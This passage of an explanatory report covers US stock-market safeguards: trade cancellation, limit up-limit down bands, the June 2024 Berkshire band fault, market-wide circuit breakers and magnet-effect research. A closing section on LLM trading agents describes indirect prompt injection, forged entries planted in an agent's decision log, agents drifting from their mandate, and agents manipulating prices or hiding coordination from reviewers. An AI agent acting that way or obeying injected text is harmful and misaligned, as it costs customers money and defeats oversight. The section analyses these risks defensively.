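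Cancelling trades also hurt some investors. Suppose a stock stood at $40 at 2:40, which puts the cutoff at $16. An investor who sold at $15.90 got the shares back, but one who sold at $16.10 did not. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $35 had only the purchase cancelled, so he had sold shares he no longer owned. If he then had to buy them at $39, he lost $4 a share instead of making $20.

The exchanges also picked the 60 percent figure after the event, so nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would stand. In September 2010 the SEC approved more definite guidelines. For an event affecting fewer than five stocks, an exchange may cancel a trade made during regular hours if its price differs from a reference price by at least 10 percent when the reference price is $25 or less, 5 percent when it is between $25 and $50, and 3 percent when it is higher. The thresholds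 are wider when many stocks are involved, reaching 30 percent for 20 or more. A firm normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review.

From June 2010 the exchanges tried a single-stock circuit breaker, which paused a stock for five minutes after its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. But the breaker acted only after a trade at the extreme price, and one erroneous trade could set it off. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, limit up-limit down (LULD), which prevents trades outside set price bands so that they don't have to be cancelled later. According to the LULD Plan's public summary, the SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019. In 2022 the exchanges narrowed the cancellation rules to match, so that a trade inside the bands during regular hours will normally stand.

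### How limit up-limit down works

Two data processors combine the quotes and trades from all US exchanges into one feed. They also calculate a lower and an upper price band for each stock and send them to every trading venue, which must prevent trades outside the bands. The calculation starts from a reference price:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The processor replaces it only if it has been in effect for 30 seconds and the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. At the start of the day, the reference price is the listing exchange's opening price, or the previous day's close if that exchange opens with a quote and no trade.

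The percentage depends on the stock's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 consists of stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and some exchange-traded products. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Stock | Previous close | Band, 9:30 to 3:35 | Band, 3:35 to 4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| Tier 2 | Above $3 | 10% | 10% |
| Either tier | $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 40% |
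| Either tier | Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 150% or $0.30, whichever is less |

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $40 at 11:00 has price bands at $38 and $42. If its five-minute average price falls 1 percent to $39.60, the reference price becomes $39.60 and the bands move to $37.62 and $41.58.

Now suppose that the stock falls to $38 within 20 seconds, before the reference price can change. The sequence is then as follows:

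1. The lowest price at which anyone offers to sell reaches $38.00, the lower band. The stock enters a limit state. Buyers can still buy at $38.00, but nobody can trade below it.
2. If buyers take all the shares offered at $38.00 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and trading continues.
3. If some of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause, which covers every venue.
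4. During the pause, people and programs can enter and cancel orders, but none of them trade.
5. The listing exchange reopens the stock with an auction at a single price.

The auction reopens the stock at the price at which the most shares can trade. With the hypothetical orders below, that price is $37.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
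| $38.00 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| $37.50 | 9,000 | 17,000 | 9,000 |
| $37.00 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| $36.50 | 19,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The new reference price is $37 and the new bands are $35.15 and $38.85. The stock is now trading below the floor that stopped it five minutes earlier. The scheme is designed to allow this. The SEC (2024) describes the pauses as a way to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", such as a fall after bad news. A program can't determine from the price whether a seller has made a typing error or is reacting to the company's results, so it pauses trading for five minutes in either case, and an auction then sets the price.

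Because the bands follow the price, sudden moves trigger pauses but gradual ones do not. If a stock fell steadily by 1 percent a minute, its five-minute average would be only about 2.5 percent above the current price, and slow updates to the reference price would add perhaps another 1 percent. The price would stay just above the lower band, and after an hour the stock would have lost about 45 percent of its value without a pause.

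If the highest bid is below the lower band but the lowest offer is still above it, the stock is in a straddle state. No trade can happen at the bid, and no countdown begins. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal, but it doesn't have to.

If a stock is still paused in the last ten minutes of the day, the listing exchange doesn't reopen it and goes straight to its closing procedure. The wider bands after 3:35 make such pauses less likely, but they let an erroneous order move the price twice as far. At 3:40 the $40 stock could trade between $36 and $44.

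### August 2015: pauses by the hundred

The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower during a worldwide sell-off. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a staff research note, counts 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. More than 1,000 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

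Most of these products were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities and whose own shares trade like a stock. An ETF should trade close to the value of its holdings, because when it trades below that value, trading firms can profit by buying the fund and selling the basket. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth, which is hard when some of the shares in it haven't opened or are paused. Mary Jo White of the SEC said some of the products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

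*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), by two SEC economists, examines what the paused funds had in common. Of the 1,569 US-listed ETFs, 302 paused. The paper excludes funds with unusual bands or missing data and compares each of the remaining 926 with its own record from earlier trading days. The average fund in this sample traded 7.5 times its usual volume in the first hour. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the least.

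The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. Funds in the quarter that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as funds in the quarter that followed it least. Investors who wanted to get out of American shares quickly would sell the funds that follow the index closely, which may explain part of the difference, but the link remained after Gerig and Murphy allowed for volume and missing orders. A fund's size and its usual dollar volume didn't predict pauses.

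Their model also perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that did not. This is limited evidence for the model, because four variables can often be made to fit 20 cases when the outcomes are already known.

In 2015 the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, or 10 percent for a Tier 1 fund. Even so, 180 of the 231 funds in the sample that paused first did so in those 15 minutes. Narrower bands would have stopped the falls sooner and protected people selling at bad prices, but they would probably have caused more pauses.

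A band can delay a recovery as much as a fall. Suppose a fund worth $100 drops to $75 for lack of buyers and reopens there with a 5 percent band, so it can't trade above $78.75. If each auction reopened the fund at the upper edge of its last band, it would need five pauses, or at least 25 minutes, before the band included $100. An auction can shorten this by reopening the fund directly at the right price, but in 2015 NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most American ETFs, restricted how far its reopening auctions could move the price.

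Afterwards, NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed adjusting the doubled bands and extending pauses until buy and sell orders were in better balance. Both ideas led to changes. Since 2017 the listing exchange has been able to extend a pause in steps, allowing the auction price to move further each time, and other venues have had to wait for it to reopen the stock unless a technical fault prevents it from doing so. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) ended the doubled bands at the open for all stocks, and at the close for Tier 2 stocks above $3.

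Another problem was that two funds with nearly the same holdings could be in different tiers and so have different bands. In 2023 the exchanges behind the LULD Plan proposed moving almost all exchange-traded products to Tier 1, which would halve the band for a Tier 2 fund priced above $3. The plan's public summary still places only selected exchange-traded products in Tier 1.

### June 2024: the bands themselves were wrong

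On 3 June 2024 the processor for NYSE-listed stocks sent out faulty price bands. Its operator, the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), said that the fault lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 and might have come from a new software release (The Stack, 2024). The CTA fixed it by switching to its backup data centre, which was still running the previous version. Keeping the old version at a separate site limited the damage in this case, whereas old code had caused the damage at Knight Capital.

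The bands triggered pauses in up to 40 stocks, according to a NYSE statement quoted by FTF News (2024). Some may have been correct. NYSE said in notices that day, collected by Markets Media (2024), that it had to work out which pauses came from bad bands and which from real price moves, and that it would consider cancelling trades affected by the pauses that came from bad bands.

The most striking case was Berkshire Hathaway, whose Class A shares fell from about $622,000 to about $185 within seconds at around 9:50. With a correct reference price of $622,000 and even a 10 percent band, no venue could have traded the shares below about $560,000. Bad bands explain why nothing blocked trades at $185, but not who was trading at that price. Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of the broker Themis Trading, said the official account didn't make sense, because a sale at $185 should first have used up all the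 higher bids.

NYSE cancelled the trades near $185, as Pringle (2024) reported in *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett’s Berkshire Hathaway shares at a massive $620,000 discount*. The exchange set the cutoff at $603,718.30, 3 percent below $622,390, which matches the ordinary guideline for stocks above $50.

The shares stayed halted for about an hour and three quarters. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) reports that news of the crash had spread on social media and that some of the firm's clients entered market orders to buy during the halt. They presumably hoped to pay about $185. Trading resumed at 11:35:54 at $648,000. Within 98 seconds the price peaked at $741,971.39, and some clients bought at that price.

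Interactive Brokers asked NYSE and other exchanges to cancel the trades at the highest prices. The exchanges declined that evening, and NYSE later rejected the firm's claims for compensation. The firm took over many of the trades from its clients and lost about $48 million. It blames NYSE for reopening the stock with far more buy orders than sell orders and without further notice. The firm was considering legal action at the time, so its account is hardly neutral. The orders had also come from its own clients, and an exposure check that valued a market order at $185 a share would have passed it easily, although the firm doesn't say what price its checks used.

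The rise after the reopening also shows how far the bands let a price move when they are working. If a 5 percent band applied, the first ceiling was $680,400. As buyers pushed the price up, the average price rose, and the ceiling could rise with it every 30 seconds.

An exchange can reverse a trade more easily than a pause. James Angel, who co-wrote *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, asked publicly that day how anyone could cancel a halt after the fact. If a pause kept an investor from selling at 10:00, there is no trade for the exchange to correct. One processor calculates the bands for all venues, so its mistakes affect all of them at once, whereas a bad limit at one broker affects only that broker's customers.

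### Whether pauses calm trading

Supporters of pauses argue that a few minutes let people check the news, find errors and bring in buyers. Critics reply that a pause stops people from trading when they most need to, and that traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins (the magnet effect). Researchers can't settle this by simply comparing volatility before and after pauses, because pauses happen at turbulent moments and the turbulence might have grown or faded anyway.

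*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, uses Nasdaq order book data and a difference-in-differences design to compare changes around pauses with changes around similar price moves without a pause. Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price, but that volatility and the bid-ask spread rose afterwards. Traders also behaved differently before a pause began when they knew one was possible.

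European evidence is more favourable on volatility. In *Market Impacts of Circuit Breakers* (2020), a working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority, Cyrille Guillaumie and colleagues studied halts in individual securities on EU trading venues in 2016. After a halt, prices contained less noise and volatility was lower, but the bid-offer spread was wider, as in the American study. European venues set their own triggers and usually hold an auction during the interruption, so the two studies measure somewhat different things. Their disagreement on volatility could come from the design of the pauses or the choice of comparison cases.

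Both studies find that prices are more informative after a pause and that trading is more expensive. For example, if the gap between bid and offer widens from one cent to five, an investor who buys 10,000 shares pays about $200 more. That is worth paying to avoid a sale at a tenth of a stock's value, but not if the pause interrupted an ordinary reaction to news. Neither study estimates the value of preventing disastrous trades, which is the main argument for price bands.

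In the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the committee that runs the scheme compared the year's limit states, pauses and straddle states with those of 2024 and saw no need to recalibrate the bands. The committee consists of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, so it is reviewing its own work. When the SEC made its changes in 2019, one commenter asked for outside experts, such as fund advisers and broker-dealers, to join the committee.

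### Bands for overnight trading

The standard bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. That restriction will matter more once exchanges start trading overnight, which they expect to do on 6 December 2026, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD Overnight Submission Letter*. The exchanges proposed overnight bands in May 2026, and the SEC approved them after receiving no comments.

The overnight bands will cover 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., from Sunday evening to Friday morning. The exchanges describe them as an interim measure that revised protections will replace in a second phase. A five-minute average is likely to be a weaker guide to a stock's value at night, because many stocks may go much longer than five minutes without a trade, which leaves the reference price unchanged. News could then move a stock's value well outside its band before anyone trades. Neither set of bands covers 4:00 to 9:30 a.m.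 or the hours after the close.

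## Halts of the whole market

Pausing one stock helps little when investors are selling nearly all stocks, so US exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading in every listed stock at once. Most other limits let a program do a check that a person might have done, but a market-wide halt stops the programs so that people can read the news, look for buyers and find out who can still pay.

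### The 7, 13 and 20 percent levels

The trigger is a fall in the S&P 500 from its close on the previous day. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* sets out three levels:

| Level | Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

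If the index closes at 6,000 on Monday, Tuesday's levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Unlike the price bands on single stocks, these levels stay fixed all day, so a slow fall triggers them as surely as a sudden one. The late-day exception presumably exists because a halt after 3:25 would leave little time to reopen before the 4:00 close.

According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a data processor receives a new index value every second and sends a message when the index crosses a level. The exchanges then halt more than 9,000 securities, and the options exchanges stop too. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges reopen their stocks by auction. The halt gives people time to make decisions, but nobody has to approve the reopening.

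The working group called the index calculation a single point of failure. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the index, calculates it at three data centres, but no separate organisation kept a backup. The company said it intended to arrange one. A faulty index could halt trading in every stock, whereas the faulty price bands of June 2024 paused up to 40.

### October 1987 and the argument for time

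On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. The Brady report, by a task force chaired by Nicholas Brady (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), blamed much of the fall on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which institutions limit their losses by selling as prices drop, mostly through index futures. Each round of selling lowered prices, which triggered more selling. The task force estimated that these strategies required $25 billion of sales, far more than the market could absorb.

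The sellers followed a formula and could act at once. The likely buyers were investors who judge what a company is worth, and the task force observed that they "do not operate by formula". They need time to collect information before they commit money. If prices fall fast enough, the sellers all try to sell before the buyers have worked out whether the price is a bargain.

Credit was the other difficulty. Stocks, options and futures settled through separate clearinghouses, and this complexity made some lenders hesitate. Rumours that the futures clearinghouse had failed to make payments kept some investors from buying futures. No clearinghouse or major firm defaulted, but the Federal Reserve had to promise to supply money to the markets. A halt gives firms a chance to settle what they owe and find out whether such rumours are true before they trade again.

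The task force also argued that markets stop in a crisis anyway, because orders back up and dealers withdraw. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", in a passage that the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group quotes.

The first rule, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12 percent at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 (about 19 percent). Robert Kirby, who had served on the task force, thought this was far too timid. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, he suggested a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, roughly 5 percent, so that halts would become routine.

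By 1997 the exchanges had raised the first trigger to 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that on 27 October a fall of 4.54 percent was enough to stop trading, which was unintentionally close to Kirby's threshold. SEC staff noted that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, but within 24 minutes the Dow reached the second trigger and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then replaced the point triggers with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent. These were too high to stop trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the market fell about 9 percent, and in 2012 the SEC approved the present levels.

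### Selling early to avoid the halt

Critics of market-wide halts, like critics of single-stock pauses, warn of a magnet effect, in which traders who sell early to avoid a halt push the market closer to it. Subrahmanyam (1994) gave the basic argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. His model has two trading periods and includes traders who have no special knowledge of the stock but have to trade anyway, such as a fund whose investors want their money back.

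Suppose such a fund must sell 100,000 shares. If it sells them all now, it pushes the price down and loses $100,000. If it sells half now and half in an hour, it loses only $25,000 on each half, so it normally splits the sale. But a halt might come in between, and being stuck with the second half would cost the fund $225,000. The average cost of splitting is then:

$25,000 + (chance of no halt × $25,000) + (chance of a halt × $225,000)

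If the chance of a halt is 10 percent, splitting the sale costs the fund $70,000 on average and is still better than selling everything now. At 40 percent, the average cost rises to $130,000, and selling everything now is better. These figures are invented for illustration. Other funds make the same calculation, and their early sales raise the chance of a halt for everyone.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result by a different route. Their model compares two versions of one market, with and without a halt. Investors know the threshold and can adjust their holdings freely while the market is open. Once the price reaches the threshold, they must keep whatever they hold for an extended period. The argument then runs as follows:

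1. In an open market, an investor can hold a lot of stock because he can sell some of it if bad news arrives.
2. During a halt he can't sell, so the same holding is riskier. An investor who has borrowed to buy his shares is in particular danger.
3. As the price nears the threshold, he sells to get down to a holding he is willing to be stuck with.
4. Someone else has to take those shares, and the price must fall far enough to make that attractive.
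5. Prices therefore swing more near the threshold than they would without a halt, which makes the halt more likely.

None of these steps requires anyone to panic. Investors also anticipate the problem when the threshold is still some way off, so the stock price in the model is generally lower throughout. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker can raise or lower welfare, depending on how much trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

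The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that other models, in which some participants have better information than others, tend to support halts. That assumption is arguably closer to real trading. Chen's model also assumes a long closure. A 15-minute halt locks investors in for much less time, so the same incentive should be weaker.

Chen and his co-authors tested the model by using transaction data on E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how trading changed with the market's distance from the nearest threshold. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp downward moves became more likely, and volume increased. These results fit the theory, but the S&P 500 fell by 6 percent or more on only five days in that period, all in March 2020. The evidence from close to the threshold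 therefore comes mostly from one fortnight, when plenty of bad news could also explain the price swings.

### China, January 2016

China introduced its halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer cut 45 percent from the CSI 300, its main index of large companies. If the index moved 5 percent in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7 percent, the market closed for the day.

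On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27 and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42, 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. By then, share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The Chinese regulator suspended the halts that evening, saying they had amplified volatility.

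To find out whether traders were rushing to get out before a halt, Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested whether prices behaved differently as the CSI 300 fell toward a threshold. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* uses second-by-second records of Chinese index futures for the four days with halts and the ten trading days before them. The chance of a further price fall did not change, and neither did ordinary volatility. But jumps, sudden moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain, became significantly more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same.

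Jian and colleagues then looked at a period without halts in which the index moved far enough to have triggered one. The distance from the level that would have triggered a halt had no significant effect on jumps in that period. This is the best evidence that the halts themselves changed behaviour, since a large fall alone did not produce the same pattern. Jian and colleagues also say that no major economic news arrived in the four days, which is debatable because the weakening yuan was worrying investors that week.

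Other studies of the same events reached conflicting results. Wong, Kong and Li, in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found a magnet effect in the returns of both the index and individual stocks. *DO CIRCUIT BREAKERS IMPEDE TRADING BEHAVIOR?* also uses intraday data but finds no such effect between the 5 and 7 percent thresholds. After the two reopenings, traders had less than ten minutes in total before the second halts, so any finding about that interval is based on very little trading.

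### The United States, March 2020

The American levels had their first real test at the start of the pandemic. Trading halted on four days, each time at Level 1.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

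The first three halts were expected, because index futures had already fallen by their 5 percent overnight limit. On all four days, staff from the exchanges, regulators and clearinghouses were on a conference call before the index had fallen 7 percent.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other turbulent days from 24 February to 1 May. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of a halt. Second-to-second changes in quotes, which had been unusually large, soon shrank. The report concludes that they returned to January levels, but its detailed results show this mainly for exchange-traded products. In the rest of the market, they fell only to the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks.

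Some of that calm would probably have come without the halts, because three of them began within six minutes of the opening, and the working group itself says that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day. The group's members were the exchanges and FINRA, which run the halts, and its advisers came from investment and trading firms.

The group also rejected the magnet effect, arguing that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at a level unrelated to 7 or 13 percent. This is a weak test because the theory is about what traders do before a halt, and prices can keep falling afterwards for good reasons. The New York Stock Exchange, as quoted by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, instead said that on three of the four days the market stabilised near the 7 percent trigger for most of the rest of the day.

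Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges used trade and quote data for a sample of stocks around the S&P 500 cut-off to compare conditions in the minutes before and after the halts, Global Trading reports. On average, returns steadied and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The federation represents exchanges and so has an interest in the result, but its method is a more direct test than the working group's.

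It also contradicts Chen and colleagues, who found that trading picks up as the threshold approaches. The two studies cover different instruments, which may explain part of the conflict. A trader in a hurry can sell the whole index with one futures order, so trading could rise in the E-Mini while it fell in individual stocks. The Golub Center thought that prices seemed to accelerate toward the threshold in March 2020, but bad news arriving quickly would produce the same pattern.

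Hui Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index's fall approached 7 percent, and told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, the halts had little benefit, even if they also caused little harm.

### Gaps, lengths and other markets

China's failure looks much like the American one of 1997. In both, the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day.

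| Halt | First and second thresholds | Effect of the second | Time from reopening to second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | About 4.5% and 7% | Closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% and 7% | Closed for the day | About 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% and 7% | Closed for the day | About 1 minute |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7% and 13% | 15-minute halt | Not reached |

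After the first halt in China, a trader who waited risked being unable to trade until the next morning if the index fell another two percentage points. In the United States in 2020, the index had to fall another six points to trigger a second halt, which would have lasted only 15 minutes. A second threshold at 7 percent, like China's, would have closed New York for the day on all four dates, including 18 March, when the market recovered almost half of its loss by the close.

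Chen recommends setting the first threshold in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which would have meant a wider limit in China than in the United States, but China chose a narrower one. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited the Chinese experience when it suggested moving the American Level 1 back to 10 percent. The working group decided against this after March 2020, noting that the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962.

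A longer halt gives people more time to find buyers and check credit, which is the purpose the Brady report gave for halts, but it also strengthens the magnet effect by giving traders more reason to leave the market before it starts. The first halt lasted an hour in 1988, half an hour from 1996 and 15 minutes under the present rule. The exchanges justified the 1996 cut by citing their faster order-handling technology. But people can't evaluate a company or arrange a loan four times as fast as they could in 1988, so today's halt is better suited to reading the news and cancelling orders than to checking whether a trading partner is solvent.

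A halt is also less effective if trading can continue elsewhere. Subrahmanyam showed that when traders expect a halt in both a main market and a smaller one, some of them move to the smaller one beforehand, and price swings increase there. The US rule covers every stock and options exchange and off-exchange trading in listed stocks. In March 2020 the futures exchange CME halted trading manually, about a minute late each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. It now reopens its index futures five minutes before the stock market, so that stock traders have a price to go by.

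Before 9:30 a.m., the stock market's circuit-breaker levels don't apply, and futures have their own limits. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* calls for coordinated halts in those hours too. Optiver is a trading firm with its own interest in the rules.

Regulators could also use a different trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which tying a halt to volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect. Chen also wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Such a halt would be harder for traders to anticipate, but it would also be harder for the staff who manage it to prepare for. In March 2020, staff were ready on the telephone because they could see how close the index was to the 7 percent threshold.

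## Orders placed by AI agents

In most of the automated trading described so far, people chose what to trade and software carried out the choice. For example, the fund company that sold E-Mini futures in May 2010 had decided to sell, and its algorithm controlled only the pace. An AI agent can both choose a trade and carry it out. It is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that reads prices and news, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the order through a software tool. It then checks the result and repeats the process.

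### How much agents trade today

In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Traders expect a slower change. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders believed the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while.

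Traders have an interest in that forecast, but the public record on performance partly supports them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research published through August 2026. They found few audited records of AI systems trading real money, and no general AI method shown to earn lasting returns after costs. They also point out that a trading platform accepting orders from software proves only that the connection works.

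Robinhood, a broker for individual investors, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). This figure doesn't show how often the agents trade or how much money they control.

Research on trading agents has grown quickly too. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) collected 185 studies, 80 of which tested a system that makes its own trades, in a simulation, on historical data or in a live market. Only 47 of those 80 stated their assumptions about trading costs. Leaving costs out can make an agent that trades often look profitable.

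Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions in June 2026, covering the risks of herding and correlated decisions by AI agents that trade through registered brokers.

### What a broker's check still catches

Those brokers must already check the agents' orders. The market access rule covers any order that a broker sends to an exchange, and the checks depend only on the order and the account. Suppose a customer with a $20,000 limit tells an agent to buy $20,000 of a stock at $40, but the agent confuses dollars with shares and orders 20,000 shares, worth $800,000. The exposure check rejects the order, just as it would if the customer had made the same mistake.

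This independence is especially useful with an LLM because outsiders can influence the model through the text it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or message, and the model follows it. Wang and Saxena cite a test in which such attacks succeeded against three advanced models in 11 to 30 percent of cases. An attacker might get the model to try to spend $800,000, but the hidden instruction doesn't affect the broker's program, which doesn't read the web page.

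The protection holds only if the agent can't change the limit. Limits at the broker meet this condition because the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. A limit written into the agent's instructions is much weaker, since the model may not follow it or an attacker may override it. A limit that customers can raise on the broker's website is also weak if the agent logs in with the customer's password.

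Soft blocks lose most of their purpose when an agent places the order. They work by making a person reconsider, but an agent may simply dismiss the warning, in which case the same model has judged the order twice. A broker could send the warning to the customer's phone instead, but that would bring back human review, along with people's habit of approving everything. A firm would be wiser to rely on hard blocks for orders from agents.

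A firm that has a kill switch can use it on an AI agent as it would on any other software. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The survey covered AI models in general, so the figure for trading systems may differ.

### Valid orders from a bad strategy

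Manipulative orders, such as those used in wash sales and spoofing, can already pass every pre-trade check. When an agent places the orders, there may be no person who intended the manipulation. For example, a customer might ask an agent to make as much profit as possible, and the agent might find that entering and cancelling large orders moves the price in its favour. Surveillance staff can spot the pattern but will have trouble showing intent, because the customer never planned it and may not know about it.

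*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, traces this kind of problem to the gap between what an owner specifies and what the agent does when it runs. Its clearest real case is from German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36 percent where two or three of them competed, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms were not LLMs and priced petrol rather than stocks, but the case suggests that software can arrive at a harmful joint strategy without anyone asking for it.

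Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives surveillance staff a new source of evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms record and review this reasoning together with the agents' messages. They also warn against training an agent to avoid whatever reviewers flag, because it may learn to coordinate with other agents in ways that don't show up in the text.

An agent can also drift from its mandate. Suppose a customer wants $50,000 spread across large companies. Over three months, the agent sells other shares to make 40 purchases of $1,000 each in one chipmaker. Every order is small and priced correctly, and the broker's program has no record of what the customer asked for. Zhu and Cai cite a study in which AI-managed household portfolios were concentrated and did not earn significantly better returns than their risk would predict.

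A customer or broker can turn part of a mandate into a fixed limit. Wang and Saxena suggest that a program outside the model should refuse, for example, any new position above 2 percent of the portfolio. If the program tests each purchase separately, an agent managing a $50,000 portfolio could buy $1,000 of the same company's stock 40 times, because each purchase is exactly 2 percent of the portfolio. A 2 percent cap on the total holding in one company would stop the second purchase. A customer or broker cannot write an instruction like "sell if the company's prospects get worse" as a fixed limit.

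Attackers may also cause drift. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, keeps a log of its past decisions and the lessons it drew from them. Wang and Saxena found that text planted in the material it reads could add a forged decision to this log. The agent would then learn from a trade it never made, while its instructions stayed the same.

### Fifteen published designs

The same two researchers, both at Texas A&M University, examined how many published designs include their own limits. They began with 127 papers on financial LLM agents from 2023 to 2026. Two reviewers narrowed these to 40 for a full reading, and then to the 15 that described a distinct trading agent in enough detail to rate. Two experts rated each design on nine measures, four for its behaviour in a market shock and five for its security. They used a checklist to give each design full, partial or no credit for the controls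 described in its paper.

The table gives the results for the measures closest to the limits in this field.

| Measure | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of a crash | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Fast reaction to a shock | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Limits on losses | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Recovery after a crash | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Protection against false information | 0 | 8 | 7 |

None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model's output, and TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach one decision. The papers also don't describe an agent that both records where a piece of news came from and looks for a second source before trading on it.

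Wang and Saxena rated academic schemes, not systems in use. A design gets no credit for a control its paper doesn't mention, even if a working version might have one. The ratings also involve some judgment. When an AI model assessed the same papers, it disagreed with the experts on 53 percent of the ratings. Wang and Saxena conclude that the task still needs human expertise, but the disagreement could also mean that the checklist leaves more room for interpretation than they intended.

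Seven of the 15 designs have published code, and none of the seven enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. One release lacks both the risk-monitoring agent and the automatic loss limit that its paper describes. None of the releases contains code for sending orders to a broker, but anyone who connected one to a live account would be relying entirely on the broker's limits.

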